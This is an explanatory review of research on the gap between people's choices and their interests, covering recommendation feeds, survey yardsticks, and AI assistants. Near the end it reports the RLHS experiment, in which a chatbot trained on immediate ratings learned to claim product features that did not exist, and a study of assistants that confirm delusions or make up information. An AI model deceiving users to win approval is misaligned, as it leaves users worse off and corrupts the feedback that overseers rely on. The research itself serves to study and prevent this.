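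Under Occam's razor, scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour. But "the user wants nothing and follows this routine" and "all the user wants is to follow this routine" are both barely longer than that program. Changing an account in which the user maximises a reward R into one in which the user minimises −R also adds little more than two minus signs. Occam's razor therefore doesn't rule out these accounts, even when the measure of simplicity includes the program's running time.

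They also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the empty ones, and argue that this is likely because a sensible account has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that only lists what people paid doesn't have to specify which part of each price was a mistake.

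That argument has a gap, because an account can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The law of gravity is a shorter description of the planets' movements than a list of their positions, and wants and biases may likewise be the shortest description of what people do. If so, Occam's razor would narrowly favour the sensible account over the empty ones. It would also favour the sensible account over the one with both signs reversed, but only by a few symbols, which is a small difference on which to decide whether to help someone or do the opposite.

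### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about which choices count as mistakes. People must use some too, since they constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and often agree. The noisy-choice rule is one such assumption. It rules out the possibility that the woman always picks what she wants least.

Absurd accounts are easy to rule out, but it is hard to choose between those a sensible friend might believe, such as that she wants to learn but gets tired, or that she wants the work done but feels guilty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of this sort vary. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. So people can still disagree about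 whether a normative assumption is right, even when it gives the mathematical problem a single answer.

Another reply is to use evidence other than choices, most obviously by asking her what she wants. This doesn't solve the formal problem, because speaking is also behaviour, and she might say she wants to learn because it sounds good. But a system can learn a great deal from what people say if it assumes they are mostly sincere when they talk calmly about their goals. Most people would accept that assumption in ordinary cases, though it doesn't help when someone is sincere but mistaken.

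One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She stays in. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and his confident play has convinced her that he holds that pair. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to stay in. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, a reader would have to trust that a variable labelled "probability of winning" means what the label suggests, and brains have no such labels.

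A third reply is to build known human errors into the model. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, according to research that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. A system trained to copy their diagnoses could correct for tiredness if its data showed how long each doctor had been working, but typically nobody collects that information. This approach works best where errors can be recognised independently, such as from what later happened to the patient. It is harder to say what would count as an error in the woman's request for finished code.

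*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes adding such details by hand from learning the whole model of human choice from data. Researchers can learn the model when they already know what people want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player serving in a game, who presumably wants to win. With the reward fixed at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the player's choices can reveal mistaken beliefs. Applying what was learned there to how a user spends their evenings also requires assuming that people make similar mistakes in both settings.

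A system can also change what the user sees and watch how she responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) deals with confirmation bias, which can make people learn more from feedback they like than from feedback they don't. To a passive observer, a user with this bias looks the same as an unbiased user whose environment has rewards on a different scale. A researcher may be able to tell them apart by experiment, but only after specifying what kind of bias to look for. Otherwise the original theorem still applies, because a complete account of behaviour already includes the response to every possible experiment.

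### A model of impulse and reflection

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg and colleagues model the user of a feed as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. They make the normative assumption that only what benefits the reflective self counts. The company in their model cares only about its users' happiness, but it can observe only how long they stay.

The user views items one at a time. Each item takes time that would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. While her reflective self is interested, each item gives her an average value of v. After each item she stays interested with probability q, and once she loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her. She would then like to leave, but with probability p the item she has just seen appeals to her impulsive self and she goes on to the next one.

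A session therefore starts with items she wants and may continue with items she doesn't. She always wants the first item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The mean number of wanted items is

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

After that, impulse adds at least one item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. The mean number of unwanted items is

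p + p² + … = p/(1 − p)

Each wanted item has a net value of v − 1 and each unwanted item a net value of −1, so

mean session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

mean net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Both match Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas, with the cost of time set to 1. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

Two feeds might both offer items worth 3.5 on average while the user is interested. A science feed holds her interest well (q = 0.8) and appeals moderately to her impulses (p = 0.5). A gossip feed has q = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

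| | Science feed | Gossip feed |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted items | 5 | 2 |
| Unwanted items | 1 | 4 |
| Mean session length | 6 | 6 |
| Mean net benefit | 11.5 | 1 |

The two feeds have the same distribution of session lengths, as well as the same mean. A session ends after one item if she loses interest immediately and impulse doesn't keep her there. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.5 on the science feed and 0.5 × 0.2 on the gossip feed, or 10% on both. Sessions of exactly two items make up 13% on both, and the probabilities match for every other length too, because swapping q and p doesn't change them. The company therefore couldn't tell from session lengths which feed it was running, however many sessions it logged.

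Things get worse when the company tries to improve the feed. Suppose it keeps the science feed's q at 0.8 and selects items with a stronger and stronger pull on impulse:

| p | Mean session length | Mean net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 0.926 | about 17.5 | about 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she quits) | 0 (it would have been −6.5) |

Engagement rises until the feed is worth nothing to her, and then she quits. A company that looked only at session length would think it was succeeding until she left, and wouldn't know why she had. But longer sessions can also mean that she benefits more. If the company left p at 0.5 and raised q from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean session would grow from 6 items to 11 and the net benefit from 11.5 to 24.

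Impulsive appeal isn't always bad for users either, since content that grabs attention may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 3.5 to 4.5 as p rises from 0 to 1, with q still at 0.8. The best feed for the user then has p at about 0.55, while the most engaging has p at about 0.95 and again leaves her with nothing. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of benefit when no impulse is involved. People might spend hours on a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have served them better.

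Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys, among other methods, to tell the feeds apart. If users could report their benefit accurately, those who had just viewed ten items would report about 19.5 on average for the science feed and about −1 for the gossip feed. The company could also insert a suggested break. Someone still interested would carry on, while someone staying only on impulse would have a chance to leave. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so a feed that gains a lot of viewing time from autoplay probably has a high p.

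But Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions from design changes depend on the designer's intuition about how a break or autoplay affects people, which the data can't supply. The model also assumes from the start that the reflective self is right about the user's interests. Someone who feels guilty about every hour of leisure might undervalue rest on reflection, yet their session lengths could look the same as those of someone whose reflective self is right.

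### Combining ratings with choices

A system that has both choices and ratings might be able to separate what tempts people from what benefits them. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give each item two values for each user, *enrichment* (its real worth) and *temptation* (its immediate pull). Both affect choices and ratings, but the researchers assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it.

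The table below uses invented values for four activities. Enrichment gets 25% of the weight in choices and 75% in ratings, and temptation gets the rest. These weights are close to the typical ones in the researchers' simulations.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
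| Online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

Suppose the user will gamble unless the video site offers something with a higher choice score. If the site recommends the documentary, which has the best rating, she gambles and gets an enrichment of 0. If it recommends the cat video, which has the best choice score, she watches it and gets 1. If it recommends the science show without the cat video next to it, she watches the show and gets 6. As a real example, one of the researchers describes ordering *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix when it still posted DVDs, returning it unwatched four months later, and finally seeing it on a 15-hour flight.

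The table also shows that the inferred values depend heavily on the normative assumption. Assuming that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, the system infers an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1 from the documentary's choice score of 3 and rating score of 7. Under the opposite assumption, the same scores would give an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 9. That assumption isn't unreasonable, since some people rate documentaries highly because they would like to be the sort of person who enjoys them.

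Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, and it gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. It still did better when it had to estimate the values from past choices and ratings. It also did best in a simulation based on real film ratings from the MovieLens site. That data set doesn't record which films people were offered, so the researchers simulated the choices, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The tests show that the method works for people who behave as the model describes, but not how many people behave that way.

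A system that only counts choices can serve users badly even if they always choose what they value most. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a site with popular items that everyone likes fairly well and niche items that a few users love. If those few are rare enough, the site gets the most engagement by never showing niche items. Users' choices would reveal who loves the niche items, but only if the site offered them. The paper's alternative pairs a popular item with a niche one, and drops the niche items if a user's choices suggest that they aren't for her. In one example, where the site gives future visits almost as much weight as today's, this raised the value to users by 53% and cut engagement by only 0.12%.

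### How accurate does the model of people have to be?

Normative assumptions let a system infer interests from behaviour despite the no-free-lunch theorem, but they will be partly wrong. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed model of human choice and how people really choose *misspecification*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of behaviour will be completely free of it. So it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error about what people want.

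*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which the inference error is large. A simulated person on a grid can walk to a reward at the bottom or a larger one at the top, but looks only a few steps ahead and so sees only the bottom one. An observer who assumes the noisy-choice rule concludes that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one. Across the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming this rule harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the observer knew what kind of irrationality to expect, the irrationality sometimes made the person's wants easier to infer.

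*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, for any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is wildly wrong. The construction is contrived, though, because it alters the person's tendencies at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

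The good news is a limit on the error when behaviour responds smoothly to rewards:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the person's real ones and grows as the two differ more. The constant c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible rewards. With a model error of 0.05, the limit is 0.1 if c is 1, but 10 if c is 0.01. So the guarantee is only useful if people's behaviour reveals enough about what they want.

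The smoothness condition roughly requires that if raising a reward makes some action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The condition fails for someone who tries harder as a prize grows but freezes under the pressure once it gets large enough. Hong and colleagues found that it can also fail in simple navigation problems.

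They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The system had to infer where the pad was from how people flew. Players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed expert flying got the location wrong. The inferred location became steadily more accurate as the researchers mixed more of the players' real habits into the model.

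That is encouraging for designers who want to improve their models of people step by step. But only one number was unknown, and the researchers could check the answer because they had placed the pad themselves. They also assumed that behaviour, correctly modelled, points to one true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this holds only if someone supplies the model.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a given size, and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The two findings are compatible because the guarantee from Hong and colleagues holds only under the smoothness condition and is weak when c is small. The programming example suggests that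 ordinary cases can be sensitive too, since allowing for the woman's deadlines reduced a fairly confident conclusion to little better than chance.

If a designer can't make the model accurate, the system can at least rely less on the choices the model probably gets wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this idea to the comparisons that train chat assistants. It sets β separately for each comparison, according to how likely the answers are to trigger a bias in the rater. If two answers start with equal scores, cutting β from 1 to 0.2 makes the rater's choice change those scores only a fifth as much. Someone still has to decide what counts as a bias, for example whether a rater who prefers the more flattering answer has made a mistake or likes kindness.

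## How is the gap between choices and interests measured on recommendation platforms?

A click doesn't show whether the viewer was glad of it afterwards. Researchers who study feeds therefore compare people's choices with other evidence about their interests. They mostly use five yardsticks:

| Yardstick | Typical question or procedure | Assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted content | "Do you want to see posts like this?" | People know what they want and say so | They may not know, or may say what sounds good |
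| Time well spent | "Was this video worth your time?" | People judge an experience well once it is over | They can't see what they would have done instead |
| Ideal choice | "How much would you ideally want to read this?" | The person's ideals match their interests | Someone who feels guilty about leisure may undervalue rest |
| Willingness to pay | "What would you pay for this each month?" | People pay more for what benefits them more | Answers depend on income, and people also buy things they regret |
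| Assigned abstention | Pay a random group to stay away, then compare moods | A change in mood reflects the platform's value | The result depends on what people do instead |

Each yardstick therefore needs a normative assumption of its own.

Even questions that sound alike can get different answers. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions about recommended videos: whether the video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and whether they were likely to come back for more like it. Answers to the last question had a correlation of 0.58 with "matches your interests" and 0.63 with "worth your time", and even the higher figure means that one answer accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. The researchers favoured the question about coming back because it best predicted whether people returned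 the next day. That prediction is useful to a platform, but it is weak evidence that viewers benefit, since a viewer may correctly expect to return to a feed she wishes she could stop using.

### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter (now X) selected for its users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, to form a chronological feed.

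Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said whether it was hostile to the other side and how it affected their view of each side.

The chronological feed provides a baseline, which is needed because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so only the difference between the feeds can be due to the algorithm. Users might still welcome that difference if they prefer the angriest posts from the accounts they follow. The question about whether they wanted such tweets tested this.

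The researchers pre-registered the study, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint lists a few departures from that plan. For example, the researchers ran out of money after 1,730 pairs of feeds instead of the planned 2,000, and let people take part up to four times. They also gave some of the hostility questions the wrong answer options, so they reduced all those answers to yes or no. These departures seem unlikely to have produced the main results, and every statistically significant result among the 26 outcomes remained significant after a correction for testing so many.

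| | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets expressing anger | 18% | 26% | +0.47 |
| Political tweets expressing anger | 52% | 62% | +0.75 |
| Political tweets hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% | +0.24 |
| Tweets of a kind the user wants | 63% | 65% | +0.06 |
| Political tweets of a kind the user wants | 60% | 56% | −0.18 |

The last column shows each difference, calculated from the full answer scales, relative to how much chronological feeds vary from user to user. For hostility, non-political tweets count as not hostile.

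Readers also felt angrier after reading the tweets that the engagement ranking selected (0.27 standard deviations) and worse about their political opponents (0.17). They reported more of all four emotions, including happiness. The researchers had expected people to feel happier but less angry, on the theory that platforms keep the algorithms that bring users back.

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site than the chronological feed did. But it was barely better overall at showing people the tweets they said they wanted, and it was worse for political tweets. Unwanted tweets made up 13% of both feeds, but the unwanted share of political tweets rose from 16% in the chronological feed to 22% in the engagement ranking.

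Anger may not explain all of that rise. About three quarters of the participants leaned left, and the engagement ranking raised the right-leaning share of the political tweets they saw from 8% to 16%. Some of them may have objected to the opposing views more than to the angry tone. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people who rate 20 tweets in a row may not react as they do when scrolling.

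### What if the feed followed people's answers?

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed, in an analysis they had not pre-registered. They gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, and they broke ties at random.

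The feed ranked by stated preference had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they affected readers' feelings about either side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed calmer but also more in line with what its reader already believes.

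That result depended partly on how ties were broken. People said yes to about 13 out of 20 tweets, so a typical user wanted more tweets than the feed had room for, and the tie-breaking rule had a lot of influence on which ones appeared. When the researchers broke ties by whether tweets were hostile, instead of at random, the feed had much less hostility without the extra tilt towards the reader's own side. This is an attractive compromise, but it adds a judgment about healthy debate that the users had not made. The researchers also had only 20 tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce.

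Other evidence suggests that letting people arrange their own feeds may not reduce their exposure to opposing views. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults had arranged themselves with a feed ranked for engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random orderings did, but exposed them to opposing views to a similar degree. Participants also said they wanted a range of political perspectives. However, 30% of those interviewed were political independents, who may be more open to both sides than most people.

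In the Facebook audit described earlier, ranking by stated preference reduced the bias towards users' own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalties may be more deliberate than those biases. If so, asking people to reflect will remove some biases but not those they endorse.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

The Twitter survey asked what people wanted, without separating what attracts them from what they would like to be attracted to. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked about both in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). In their study, 898 people rated posts about 52 news articles for how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they ideally would want to. The researchers then trained models to predict a person's two ratings for ten of the articles from that person's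 responses to the other 42.

In the pre-registered main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. A random third of participants got the article they would supposedly most want to read as their recommendation, another third got the one they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got a random article. Participants chose between the recommended article and one drawn at random from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whichever they had chosen, so the later ratings include those of people who would have skipped it.

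Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat random ones on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to pick an article with personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to pick one about a celebrity-style paternity scandal.

| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
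|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

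All of these differences are statistically significant. A company would choose the actual-preference model if it counted clicks or asked people how much they enjoyed the article, but the other model if it asked whether they felt better off.

The size of the gap probably isn't typical of ordinary feeds, because the researchers chose the ten articles partly for how far actual and ideal ratings diverged. In the training data, switching from the actual-preference pick to the ideal-preference pick lowered the actual rating by only 4 points out of 100 and raised the ideal rating by 15. Real choices may rarely offer such a favorable trade-off.

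A deeper problem with the measure of benefit is that someone who says she would ideally read about pensions may, for the same reason, say that reading about them left her better off. The researchers did not check whether the finance tips improved anyone's finances. Willingness to pay is a weaker test than it looks because nobody had to pay. In the pilot study, almost half of the participants said they would pay nothing, and in the main experiment the researchers capped answers at $15 to limit the influence of implausible ones. The 35-cent difference supports the other results but adds little independent evidence.

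### Paying people to stay away

Abstention experiments ask people how they feel, so participants don't have to judge whether a platform is good for them. In the largest one, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would see themselves as taking part in the same kind of study. Afterwards everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

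Among Facebook users, the longer break improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations. Among Instagram users, the improvement was 0.041, which missed the pre-registered threshold for significance after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes in the wider study (p = 0.14). They cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions, so the effect of leaving Facebook was a little over a fifth as large. The Facebook effect seemed larger for people over 35 and the Instagram effect larger for women under 25, but these findings were exploratory.

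Phone tracking showed that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared using these platforms with using other apps. The effect might have been larger or smaller if people had spent that time with friends. The experiment also measured the effect of one person leaving while most of their friends stay.

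The payments make the result harder to interpret. Participants had agreed to leave for $25 a week, and presumably many would not have left for nothing. Yet those who stayed away longer felt slightly better. The experiment can't establish which of two explanations is right. Participants may have overestimated how much they would miss the platform, or they may accept slightly worse moods in return for something a mood survey doesn't measure, such as news of relatives or a local group.

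Mood is also too insensitive a measure for designers to use in deciding which posts to rank first. If giving up Facebook entirely changes mood by 0.06 standard deviations, a better ranking may well change it by less, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports an experiment in which 9,386 people used altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between parties, by 0.03 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on well-being.

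### Field tests on video platforms

Some companies now train their rankings partly on survey answers. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou asks some viewers whether they are satisfied with the video they are watching. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of viewers who see it click on it. That is less than one response per 10,000 views, so in ordinary training the answers would have little effect compared with the data about viewing time. The researchers trained a separate part of the model on the survey answers and used it to adjust the main ranking.

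In a seven-day randomised trial on two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger effects. The company added to its short-video ranking a prediction of how viewers would rate each video's match to their interests. In tests with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

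Meta also gives a rough measure of how poorly behaviour can reflect interests. When its earlier rules classified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The survey-trained model raised this to 63.2%.

In both trials, people gave better ratings and watched or engaged more. This is also possible in the two-self model, where more worthwhile items make sessions longer. But the trials tested modest adjustments to rankings that still relied heavily on engagement. They don't show what would happen if satisfaction and viewing time conflicted, and a company has less reason to launch or publicise a change that cuts viewing time. The ratings also came from the same kind of survey that the models were trained to predict, so they are not an independent check on whether viewers benefited.

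*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which is unrelated to the *ComPASS* test of AI companions, is a much smaller study of preferences that users worked out as they went along. It tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that occasionally asks people about their preferences while they scroll and adjusts the feed to match. For ten days, 15 people used either the full system or a version in which they had to start every change themselves. Those with the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the other group. Videos they wanted to see made up 49.3% of their feeds, compared with 20.3% for the other group.

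### The case against relying on self-report

All of these measures depend on what people say about themselves. Even assigned abstention ends with a questionnaire. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more. Milli and colleagues note that stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, or may reflect what participants think the researchers want to hear. A viewer gives up nothing when she gives a flattering answer, but she at least has to spend time on what she chooses.

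People may also have no settled preference to report, but they will still answer a survey that requires a response. Barua and colleagues add that people who notice something wrong with a feed rarely say what it is.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) supports this worry. After an interview about what they wanted, 48% of participants preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed, and 29% preferred the baseline. When participants filled in a structured form instead, the figures were 33% and 28%, too close to show any preference. If people could already describe what they wanted, the form should have worked about as well as the interview. The interview may have helped them discover what they wanted, though it may also have suggested some of those wants to them.

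The few people who answer surveys may also differ from other users. Kuaishou shows its question only after seven seconds or half of the video, so it never surveys people who skip at once. Bakhshi and colleagues also surveyed people about skipped videos, and weighted the answers to match the wider population's age, region and past use. Weighting can't correct for differences that the platform doesn't record, such as how much people trust the company.

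These are good reasons not to treat survey answers as conclusive, but they don't make clicks a better guide to interests. A person who can't explain why she stayed on a feed for an hour may still know that she regrets it. People also don't always give the answer that sounds best. The Twitter users said yes to many attacks on their opponents, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to seem fair-minded, although a committed partisan might be proud of that answer.

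Behaviour can also provide a partial check on what people say. People who used the full version of Compass spent 58.7% of their viewing time on videos they had asked for, which made up 49.3% of their feed. If they had asked for those videos only because it sounded good, they would presumably have skipped them. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few participants and all of them knew that researchers were studying them. But neither clicks nor surveys could have supplied it alone, because the ordinary feed had offered these people much less of what they said they wanted.

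## How is the gap measured when people use AI assistants?

People usually rate an assistant's advice before they have acted on it, whereas they have usually watched some of a video before they rate it. The thumbs-up button appears under the answer, so a person who asks which laptop to buy, or whether to text an ex, can press it before the laptop arrives or the ex replies. At that point she can judge whether the answer was clear and plausible, but she can only guess how the advice will turn out.

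This hardly matters for some requests. A person who asks for a word that means "happy" can tell at once whether she likes the suggestions. The woman who is learning to program also sees immediately that her code runs, but she may not find out for months whether she can write any herself, so her thumbs-up can only reflect the code.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Early ratings are a problem partly because the assistant can influence them, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue. A user who has just finished a chat rates it partly by what she expects to happen:

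expected benefit = Σ P(outcome, as she sees it) × value of that outcome

The Σ means she adds this up over all the outcomes she considers possible. An assistant can raise the total by giving better advice, or by making a good outcome seem more likely than it is.

Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. An honest assistant tells her that none of them will do, so she expects 0. A dishonest one tells her that set A has 8K, and she is 90% convinced, so she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. She would rate the false answer higher if asked immediately, but the honest one higher once the television arrives, because she then has a set worth −1 to her when buying nothing would have left her at 0.

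Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and in medicine or finance it could let people come to harm. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, in a method called "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation" (RLHS). They built three advice tasks where a user chooses a product, a restaurant or an online course. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of three options, but the user has to ask about them. A larger language model plays the user, picks an option or none, and then chooses which of two such conversations it prefers. In the usual method it makes this comparison immediately, while in the hindsight version it first learns how the choice turned out, for example whether the television had the required resolution. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train small Llama models from Meta.

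They scored the actual benefit by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an option without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable option scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable set is $800 scores 0.8.

In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings made simulated users more and more satisfied while their actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the ratings came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

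The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who shopped for items that had to meet an assigned requirement. Participants rated the chat after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement, and could keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
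|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one of them left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, initial ratings did not correlate significantly with how much users benefited.

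The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because these shoppers depended on the chatbot for every fact, were not buying for themselves, and were talking to a small model from 2024. But the experiment shows that immediate ratings can stay the same even when the benefit differs greatly.

An imperfect simulation can still help. If the simulator never sees what the chatbot told the user, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But it could still learn the simulator's mistakes. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicted that everyone who takes a certain course finds a job, training would favour recommending that course.

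It is also easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody can check in the same way whether a user should leave her partner. A simulation of her life in five years would mostly reflect the simulator's assumptions. Anthropic, which has studied the personal guidance people seek from Claude, says many questions remain open about what good AI guidance means and how to measure it.

### Handing judgment to the assistant

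When nobody can score the outcome, researchers can look for conversations in which the user seems to have stopped judging for herself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues did this in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), using 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values.

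A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control creates the potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on how the doctor behaves.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below for severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

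| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the assistant | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each type. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the first type's rate of 0.076% would still mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

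The cases clustered in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5% for health and about 5% for society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Users had mostly asked for what Claude gave them, which was a verdict on whether they were in the wrong or a finished message to text back.

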